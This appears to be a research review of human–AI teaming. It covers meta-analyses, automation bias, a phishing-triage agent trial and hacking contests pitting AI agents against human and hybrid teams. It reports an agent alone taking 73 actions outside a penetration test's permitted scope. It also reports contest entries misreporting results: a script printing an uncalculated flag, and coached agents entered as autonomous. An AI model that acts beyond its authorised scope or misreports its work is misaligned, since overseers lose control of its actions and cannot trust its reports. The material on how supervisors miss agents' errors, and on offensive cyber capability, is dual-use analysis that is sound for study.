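The AI helped people a good deal, but on average the team still did worse than its stronger member working alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the stronger member.

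The results varied widely. Nearly 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. The type of task and the relative strength of the people and the AI significantly affected the team's results. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated how confident it was did not, although researchers had put much effort into both features.

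In a deciding task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "malignant" or "benign". In a creating task, they produce something open-ended, such as text or an image. Teams did significantly better at creating than at deciding, but the result for creating rests on only 34 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Even in the 2026 update, which covered only generative AI, the kind best suited to creating things, teams did worse on average than the stronger party. Hacking involves both kinds of task, because an attacker has to build something that works and keep choosing which lead to follow and when to abandon it.

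### Fake reviews and birds

One experiment in the meta-analysis shows how much the relative strength of the human and the AI matters. It kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
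| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI than without it, but they would have gained another 4 points by accepting all its answers.

They could have reached 69% without any ability to tell good advice from bad. If someone sides with the AI at random with probability *p* whenever they disagree, their expected accuracy is 55% + *p* × (73% − 55%), which gives 69% when *p* is 78%.

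On the bird images, choosing at random in this way could not produce more than 81%. To reach 90%, people must have had some idea when the AI was wrong. They must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they replaced any of its correct answers with wrong ones.

The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so to match the AI alone, the team needed the same ratio of rescue rate to spoiling rate in each, about 2.7. The tasks differed in how well people could do them without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

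The seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed fit this pattern. Teams achieved synergy in the three where the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI, although in one of these their lead was only about a percentage point. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI alone.

If the same holds for other technical work, a person whose skill stays constant while the AI improves will at first improve on the AI's results, as the bird-watchers did, and later fail to, as the review readers did. The person may still do better with the AI than without it long after that point.

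### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments were very different from a hacking contest. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a predefined set of options. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better on average than the stronger party alone, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

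The search also ended in mid-2023, before agents could carry out long technical tasks. Few of the experiments involved a live opponent. For example, someone who writes a fake hotel review is trying to deceive the reader, but finishes writing before the experiment starts and so cannot respond to how the reader checks it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their analysis does not include tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone. This gap could matter more for hard security problems. An example would be a challenge that neither the agent nor the expert can solve until the expert recognises the significance of something the agent has found.

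A referee raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, which an average score can hide. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

This could reverse a result. Suppose an AI working alone makes 50 small errors and 2 disastrous ones in a thousand cases, while the same AI with a supervisor makes 90 small errors and 1 disastrous one. The team is less accurate, but if a disaster does as much harm as 100 small errors, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 250 small errors to 190. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason and suggest measures that weigh errors by the harm they do. This does not show that supervisors actually catch disastrous errors, which depends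 on whether they are still paying attention when one occurs.

### Pooling judgements instead of overruling them

In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and could reject it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers from people and AI without letting anyone reject the AI's answer. They used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with the 40,762 diagnoses the doctors had entered. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

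Doctors could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model listed five. A program matched these to a standard medical vocabulary so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer. The first diagnosis on a list earned 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on accuracy in a separate set of cases, with a different weight for each model and a single weight for all doctors.

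Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists disease A and then disease B, while a doctor with a weight of 0.8 lists B and then C. A scores 1, B scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and C scores 0.4. The group's answer is B, although nobody looked at the model's first choice and rejected it.

The five models combined were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and four of the five were individually better than the average doctor. Adding a single doctor to any one model still improved its results. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual doctors named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five doctors in 55% to 65%.

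Doctors and models also tended to make different mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model who were both wrong. The medical vocabulary contained more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers were spread across many diagnoses while correct answers added points to the same one. On a yes-or-no question this advantage disappears, because any two wrong answers are the same.

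These groups were simulated, and the doctors had worked alone. The platform also selected cases partly for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in clinics. Adding doctors helped the best model least. Since all five models are now old, a current model would probably gain even less.

A person who can overrule an AI has to solve the problem and also judge whether to trust the AI's answer. If their answer is pooled with the AI's instead, they only have to solve the problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements using ten data sets of choices between two options, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or whether a video was a deepfake. The data included more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people.

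In the usual arrangement, the person saw the AI's advice and then made the final choice. In the alternative, a person and the AI judged each case separately. Their answer stood if they agreed, and otherwise a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. The researchers simulated the alternative by combining existing judgements from people who had worked without AI.

The tiebreaking procedure was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points when Berger and colleagues pooled them. The difference came from what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed:

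| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their original answer, whether or not the AI was right. Based on these figures, advised people correctly settled about 17.5 disagreements per 100 cases (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), and tiebreakers correctly settled about 21.

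But always siding with the AI would also settle 21 correctly. On these averages, the tiebreaking procedure did better than an advised person but not clearly better than the AI alone. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Some of its advantage may come from that extra person, so a fairer comparison would have given the advised person a second opinion too.

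Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the procedure's accuracy when everyone's errors are independent. If the AI is right with probability *a* and each person with probability *h*, the accuracy is

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. Subtracting *a* and rearranging shows that the procedure beats the AI alone when

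(*h*/(1 − *h*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*)

A person can therefore be much less accurate than the AI and still improve the result.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy each person must exceed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | about 81% |
| 99% | about 91% |

Real people fall short of these predictions because their errors are not independent of the AI's. When the AI had wrongly disagreed with the first person, the tiebreakers were right less than half the time, which suggests that those cases were hard for everyone. Even with independent errors, people who are barely better than chance make the combination less accurate than the AI alone. In another set of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the formula gives just under 70% for the combination.

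Pooling is more promising when a program can check the answer, as in a Jeopardy-style CTF. A correct answer then doesn't need a majority, so a person and an agent working separately solve every challenge that either can solve. The doctors named 30% to 38% of the diagnoses a model had missed, and pooling would have kept all of these if a program could have confirmed them. However, the person has to attempt the whole problem, which on a task that takes many hours may mean doing a lot of work the agent would have finished anyway.

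### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In many workplaces, a person's job is to watch an automatic system and step in when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why this is harder than it sounds.

One difficulty in supervising machines is staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

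Taking over from the machine is also difficult. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years supervising may have become a beginner again. Supervisors take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act immediately has no time to do this.

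Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If an organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject. She called this "an impossible task". The people reading hotel reviews were in a similar position, since they could see the AI's answer but had little ability to test it themselves.

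Bainbridge expected loss of skill to grow worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and she warned that later generations would not have that experience. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they might require the most spending on training. She argued mainly from earlier studies and industrial experience, and did not measure how large these effects were.

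*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with a simulated flight. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part. Half of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only their instruments, and they did better.

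*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to *omission errors*, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and *commission errors*, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite other information that contradicts it. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because people can question a specific recommendation but have nothing to react to when the machine reports nothing.

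*Complacency* is a related failure, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely enough because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both problems in 2010. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

Some complacency is reasonable, because checking finds fewer errors as a system becomes more reliable. Someone who checks 100 outputs perfectly will find about ten errors if the system is right 90% of the time, but only about one, for the same effort, if it is right 99% of the time. Research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* found that keeping people checking consistently requires sharply higher pay as the AI becomes more reliable.

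People can also check too much. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Participants in Berger and colleagues' study similarly rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. So a supervisor may trust a machine too little in one setting and too much in another.

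### Routine performance and recovery

The risks of supervision depend on how much the machine does. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared less automated designs with more automated ones. A less automated system might only collect information, while a more automated one might also interpret it, choose an action or carry it out.

The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. In the 16 experiments that measured performance while the machine worked normally, more automation went with better performance (average tau 0.51). In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the machine had broken down completely, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34). People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on.

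The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only gathered or interpreted information with systems that also helped choose the action. The correlation with normal performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. People who still have to choose each action seem to keep up with the situation better than people who watch a machine choose. However, the researchers found this pattern by looking through their results afterwards, and it rests on very few experiments.

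Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can work out in advance. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which gives some support to their caution. The direction of the effect is still plausible for hacking, because an agent that chooses and carries out its own actions leaves the person with little recent experience of the target.

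A complete breakdown is also the easiest kind of failure to notice. An agent may instead continue confidently along a useless line of attack, and a supervisor has to notice the failure before recovering from it. The recovery figures don't measure how often supervisors would notice such a failure.

### Security analysts with an AI agent

Similar experiments with security staff and modern agents are still rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) states that there is little evidence on how different indications of an AI's reliability affect analysts' decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys research on the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. It found that most systems either act automatically or pass information to an analyst who decides, and that very few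 let the person and the AI adapt to each other.

The most informative recent experiment is Microsoft's test of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each judge whether 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious were malicious or harmless. One group had no AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with the emails it considered malicious listed first. A third received the emails in that same order without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

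The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing its verdict on a few emails and supplying a plausible but false justification for each. Each analyst who could see the verdicts received one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono also told these analysts roughly how accurate the agent was.

Analysts working with the agent overlooked 46% of the malicious emails it had labelled harmless, while analysts without it overlooked 17% of the same kind of email. This is a large automation bias among professionals who knew the agent could be wrong. False alarms had much less effect. The error rates were 54% with the agent and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts with the agent spent more time on malicious emails than the group without AI did, so they were not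 simply approving its warnings.

Bono also calculated how well analysts would do under the product's normal procedure, in which the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts review only the rest. The calculation uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision*, the share of flagged emails that are malicious, with *recall*, the share of malicious emails that are flagged.

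| Agent's accuracy | Analysts alone | Analysts with agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, as on the original emails | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 80% precision and 80% recall | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The agent greatly improved the analysts' results, but the analysts did not improve on the agent's results in either case. The perfect agent made no errors for them to correct, and they rejected 12% of its correct warnings. With the less accurate agent, they removed enough false alarms to raise precision from 0.80 to 0.88, but they also dismissed real attacks, which lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.70. The gap between the team's overall score of 0.77 and the agent's 0.80 is small, and someone concerned mainly with false alarms might still prefer the team.

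Most of the time saved came from dividing the work between analysts and the agent. Under the normal procedure, with the agent's original accuracy, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to analysts skipping the emails the agent classified as harmless, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Bono's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people would help by checking the emails the agent wanted to close. Among 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall would miss about 24 attacks. Analysts checking the roughly 880 emails it labelled harmless would catch about 13 of those attacks but raise about 120 false alarms. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In the experiment's payment scheme, correctly identifying a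 malicious email earned four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one, and at that rate the false alarms would outweigh the attacks caught. The review might still be worthwhile if one missed email could let an intruder into the whole network.

These estimates are uncertain because Bono planted the errors, and a real agent's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The emails were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could learn how to get messages labelled harmless. No human would check those messages under the normal procedure, and the agent's miss rate could rise well above what Bono measured.

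## Two university hacking contests that compared levels of autonomy

Microsoft's analysts lowered their agent's score partly by rejecting correct warnings. The flag checker in a Jeopardy-style CTF largely rules out that mistake, so people should find it easier to improve on an agent's score there. Two contests in 2025 compared people using an AI assistant, agents working alone and hybrids of the two. Tang and colleagues, from IBM Research and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, studied one held on campus. Xi and colleagues ran the other across three world regions as part of Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), a student-run event.

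Hybrids did best in both contests. But the hybrid results come from one agent in the first contest and three teams in the second, and neither contest randomly assigned participants to levels of autonomy.

### The William & Mary contest

The contest lasted 24 hours. Its organisers wrote 17 new challenges with help from a security firm, so no AI model could have seen published solutions. The nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, the six medium ones 500 and the two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700. They covered cryptography, digital forensics, websites, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) and a mixed category that included coding and hardware.

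Ninety-five people competed, and the published solve rates imply 43 teams. Forty-one of the competitors joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played a CTF before. Tang and colleagues gave them a chat assistant that offered three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, and collected 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The assistant suggested commands, which participants typically ran themselves before pasting the output back.

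According to William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer*, a news report on the event, people in the study could also use any other AI tool they preferred. The logs therefore don't include all the help they had, and the "human" scoreboard contained hybrid teams. Because no group had to work without AI, the contest can only compare ways of using AI and can't measure how much AI improved on people alone.

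### Weak prompts and missing context

Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine solutions with it or ask it to check their ideas. During the contest, they mostly delegated. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". On average, participants delegated more than twice as often as they refined, checked and rejected suggestions combined.

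Most participants had said they would want to understand a command before running it. The median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant returning its output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought the users in them were doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

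Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a clear result, compared with 27% for novices. AI errors were also more common in novices' conversations, at 42% against 17%. Novices received 91% of the models' safety refusals, sometimes because of how they had worded a harmless request. The autonomous agents, using the same models on the same challenges, did not have these problems.

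Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had solved with AI, which weakens their comparison between experienced and inexperienced users. Someone who has solved more than ten such challenges probably knows more about both hacking and prompting, and each could explain part of the gap.

The reviewer's comparison of individual conversations is more convincing. Expert users told the assistant what they thought was happening and gave it the relevant details. For instance, one high-scoring team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. On a difficult hardware challenge, a team that supplied this kind of information solved the entire first part, getting further than any of the three agents whose logs the reviewer examined. A second team supplied little and made no progress. On an easier coding challenge, the first team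 gave the AI only the original text and failed, as all the autonomous agents had. The same people helped only when they had something to add, although this is one reviewer's reading of a handful of conversations.

People seem to have contributed knowledge of the subject rather than contest experience. Eight of the ten highest-scoring participants had attended two or fewer CTFs, but almost all of them rated their knowledge of the subject as at least intermediate. Skill with AI could make up for some missing knowledge. Among people who knew little about hacking, 64% of those who had used AI for it before achieved middling or high scores, while 85% of those who hadn't solved at most one challenge. One complete beginner did well by asking the assistant to explain things and then using the answers to give it better tasks.

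Teams also changed how much they delegated to the AI during the day. Less experienced users and lower-scoring teams gave it larger and vaguer tasks as time passed. They might start by asking for a particular command and end by asking what to try next. Higher-scoring teams started by delegating whole challenges, which quickly earned the easy points, then broke the remaining challenges into smaller pieces. The overall increase in delegation therefore partly reflects weaker teams running out of ideas.

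Some users kept submitting the same challenge to the AI, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and say it succeeded only 13% of the time, but their appendix defines the 13% as the share of repeats that ended in failure. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether repeating was worse than the alternatives. Repeated attempts can work well for an autonomous agent, as the earlier comparisons of computing budgets showed. These users lost much of that benefit by staying in one conversation, which kept the AI's earlier mistakes in its context.

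### Twelve agents on the same challenges

Tang and colleagues tested four agent systems on the challenges, running each system separately with the three Claude models available to participants. One was Claude Code, a general programming agent. Two came from academic work on CTFs. The fourth was a proprietary security agent whose developers had done well in an AI-only contest run by Hack The Box, a hacking-training company. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. On Sonnet 4.5, the limits were $3, $5 and $10.

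| Challenges solved, out of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run (the paper also gives $95.32). Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 and would have come third. That score slightly overstates its performance, because Tang and colleagues tried six versions of its instructions and reported the best result.

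The paper reports that the winning agent ran for roughly four hours, about a fifth of the contest's length. The average times it lists for each type of challenge add up to nearly 15 hours across all 17 challenges, so the four-hour figure presumably leaves out much of the time spent on failures. This matters less in practice because an agent can work on several challenges in parallel.

The paper's statement that "agents beat most humans" is true of the best configurations, but half of the twelve solved three challenges or fewer, while the average human team solved 4.3. Changing the system around Sonnet 4.5 raised its solves from 3 to 12. The two stronger systems could install tools as needed and type commands directly into a terminal, while the academic agents had to use a fixed set of specially written tools, which failed on tasks such as keeping a web session open.

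This difference in tools also complicates the comparison with people. A participant assisted by a chatbot had to read each suggestion, run it and report back, while an agent could do all of that by itself. Part of the agents' lead may therefore come from not having to relay messages through a person, rather than from removing the person's judgement.

The paper also argues that people and agents have complementary strengths, with people better at reverse engineering and agents better in other categories. Its figures give this only slight support. On average, 20% of human teams solved each reverse-engineering challenge, compared with 17% of the agent configurations. The paper reports larger gaps for other categories, but it calculates them by adding up the gaps on individual challenges. The agents' lead of 56 percentage points on the mixed group, for example, averages 11 points across the group's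 five challenges. People had their biggest lead on a cryptography challenge, which 63% of human teams and 33% of the agents solved, even though cryptography was supposedly the agents' best category.

### Three hints to a stuck agent

The proprietary agent had a mode that let a person watch its progress and step in. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to use that mode on the five challenges the agent had failed. The developers solved two, one easy and one medium judging by the points, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest.

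The paper describes one of these rescues, on a reverse-engineering challenge involving a program with a graphical window. The program would not start because the agent's computer had no display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to fix this. A person with reverse-engineering experience intervened three times, and the agent did everything else. The person told the agent to study the program without running it, gave it a file that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later prompted it to look at more of the code.

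The person's rescue rate was two out of five, or 40%. With so few challenges, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The spoiling rate was zero because the developers revisited only failed runs, so they had no chance to spoil a successful one. In a real contest, they would have had to choose which of 17 runs to watch without knowing which would fail, and they would have wasted any time spent on runs that were going to succeed anyway.

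No test gave the agent the same extra time and money without a person. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges in Cybench, the offensive benchmark, when it had ten attempts at each. The agents at William & Mary had at most three attempts per challenge. Some of the five failures might have become successes with a fourth or fifth attempt.

The solve rates are some evidence against that explanation. None of the twelve configurations solved any of these five challenges, and at most one human team solved each. The proprietary agent's two extra solves were therefore not on challenges that other agents sometimes solved by luck. Still, most of the twelve were much weaker than the agent that failed, and all of them may have met the same obstacle. On what appears to be the challenge with the graphical program, Claude Code and the NYU agent correctly worked out most of the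 solution before the limits of their environment stopped them. Repeating the attempt in the same environment would probably have changed little.

An operator could have provided a display and the missing file before the run began, and the agent might then have solved the challenge alone. Advice to give up on a dead end is harder to replace with advance preparation, although a program that detects repeated failures could do some of this. The suggestion to search the code more widely is the clearest case of human judgement, because it depended on understanding how far the agent had got.

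The hints came from the agent's developers, who knew how it tended to behave, much as Vasik Rajlich knew the engine with which he won a freestyle chess tournament. Most of the students in the contest had never seen an agent's logs, and the conversations with the chat assistant suggest that many would have approved whatever it proposed next. The hybrid run is therefore good evidence that a few hints from the right person can help a struggling agent succeed, but much weaker evidence that hybrid teams in general would outperform an agent working alone.

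### The CSAW competition

CSAW's organisers gave every team in the main 2025 competition the same 16 challenges and ten days to solve them. Teams of up to three people chose how to work, and the organisers classified the entries as human-in-the-loop, autonomous or hybrid. Of the 75 registered teams, 38 took part, and Xi and colleagues compared the 22 that solved at least one challenge with acceptable logs.

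| Type of entry | Teams | Mean solved | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 to 8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 9 | 5 to 9 |

The first group's mean is 3.2 rather than 2.7 when calculated from the solve counts for individual challenges, but the order of the groups does not change.

The ranking of hybrid over autonomous entries is based on five teams. The two autonomous teams solved 5 and 6 challenges, and the three hybrids solved 5, 9 and 9. Randomly assigning these five scores to the two groups would give the hybrids at least this large a lead 30% of the time. The best human-in-the-loop team solved 8, more than either autonomous entry.

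The averages leave out teams that solved nothing, which could make autonomy look safer than it was. An autonomous agent that ran for ten days without finding a flag would be missing from the table, while a person who got stuck could still solve the easiest challenge (18 of the 22 teams did) by steering a chatbot by hand, and so be counted. The scoring also distorted the comparison. Solved challenges counted for only 30% of a team's marks and creativity for 50%, and an autonomous or custom-built system could earn a bonus of up to 25% even if it solved nothing. Some teams may have built an agent for the marks rather than because they expected it to find more flags.

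The required logs helped the organisers catch entries that would have blurred the distinction between categories. They rejected eight submissions over the competition's history. In one type, the log showed sensible work, but the final script printed a flag it had never calculated. In another, a team entered its agent as autonomous after someone had told it which weaknesses to look for. Without the logs, this would have counted as a success for full autonomy, although the agent had received the same sort of help that put the proprietary agent in first place at William & Mary.

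The effect of autonomy in these results is hard to separate from the teams' backgrounds. Building an agent takes programming skill, and Xi and colleagues warn that teams with more security experience probably chose the more autonomous approaches. They do not attribute the higher scores to autonomy, and they plan to test the same teams with both more and less autonomous approaches.

The competition had separate tracks for beginners and experts, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of background either, because the teams worked under different conditions. The 18 beginner teams had tutorials, five weeks and five challenges that the organisers already knew ChatGPT could solve, and all of them submitted valid entries. The two expert teams had three months and 50 challenges. The beginners' entries do show that building a basic agent no longer takes an expert, since 17 of the 18 teams used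 a simple loop around a single model.

### Where the contests agree

People in both contests mostly asked the AI for answers. Of 48 CSAW conversations that Xi and colleagues classified with the help of GPT-5.2, 29 left the problem-solving to the model and lasted fewer than two exchanges on average. Seven were real collaborations, with about ten exchanges each. Human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 classifications they checked. The person in a typical "human-in-the-loop" entry therefore contributed very little, which may be why such entries did worse than agents that kept working.

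The hybrids that did well in both contests combined an agent that could act by itself with people skilled enough to build or adapt one. Their success could equally be because people help most when they leave routine work to the agent and step in when it gets stuck, or because skilled engineers get better results with any method. Neither contest provides the evidence to separate these explanations, because no skilled team entered the same challenges both with and without intervention from the start.

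Reverse engineering is the only subject where both studies found autonomous agents behind. In the CSAW competition, the two autonomous teams solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while human-in-the-loop teams averaged 12% and hybrids 44%. But two teams attempting three challenges have only six chances, and six failures would not be unusual even at a 12% success rate. On web challenges, the autonomous teams did better than the hybrids, 50% against 33%. No team of any type solved the three hardest challenges, which required exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

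### Stronger models and a harder test

Both contests used models that have since fallen well behind. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and the next models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. In a contest of similar difficulty, an agent like that would fail few tasks, so people would have little opportunity to help.

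An earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant benefit from AI help for people attempting offensive cyber tasks, and participants almost never solved the harder ones. In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each in under an hour with little guidance. Both the models and how they were used changed between the studies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking people out of the routine work.

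CTF players also widely reported a sudden improvement around January and February 2026, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026). At one event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out physically, another was a game on a physical console, and the third required persuading the organisers in person. These challenges needed someone to get past a limit of the agent's surroundings, as the person with the missing file had done at William & Mary, but not obviously someone who understood hacking better than the agent.

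A puzzle with one flag may also be a poor test of what human judgement adds. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a *penetration test*, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses, in which nobody tells the tester how many weaknesses exist or which leads are worth following. The study matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours. The researchers then ran the same agent once by itself, with the same testing budget, and experts scored each finding by severity.

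| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope (median) | 0 | 5.5 | 73 |

The agent scored higher alone than it did when paired with the average person. But people working with the agent got deeper into the network, while the agent alone stayed in the outer part and collected many findings there. An attacker who wanted something on the internal network would therefore have preferred the team. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI, so the best people could still outscore both the agent alone and the average assisted tester.

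The people in this study gave far more than sparse hints. They intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and almost half of those interventions told the agent what to do next. After such an instruction, the agent switched to a different line of attack 39% of the time. This frequent steering may be why 13 of them got in. But Yu and colleagues had only one autonomous run for comparison, and if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in, a single run would still fail about one time in three.

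## AI entrants in large open hacking competitions

The two university contests had only a few autonomous and hybrid entries between them. Large public Jeopardy-style competitions attract hundreds or thousands of teams, so they show more clearly where an AI entrant ranks among people. But their organisers usually know less about how each team worked.

### Two contests in March 2025

In March 2025 Hack The Box and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, organised AI vs Humans, a 48-hour contest with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. The AI entrants were fully autonomous agents. Petrov and Volkov chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer. After trying one of their agents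 on older puzzles, they expected AI to solve about half of the challenges.

One account lists seven AI agents, four of which solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves. The best agent in the first account, CAI, came from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells AI security agents. It finished 20th, directly behind the 19 human teams that, according to Hack The Box, solved every challenge. Neither account mentions whether the human teams used chatbots.

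The one challenge that no agent solved was also the hardest for people. Only about 14% of human teams solved it, according to Anthropic. Hack The Box suggested that the agents might have failed because they could read code but not run it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code, which came 21st, can run programs.

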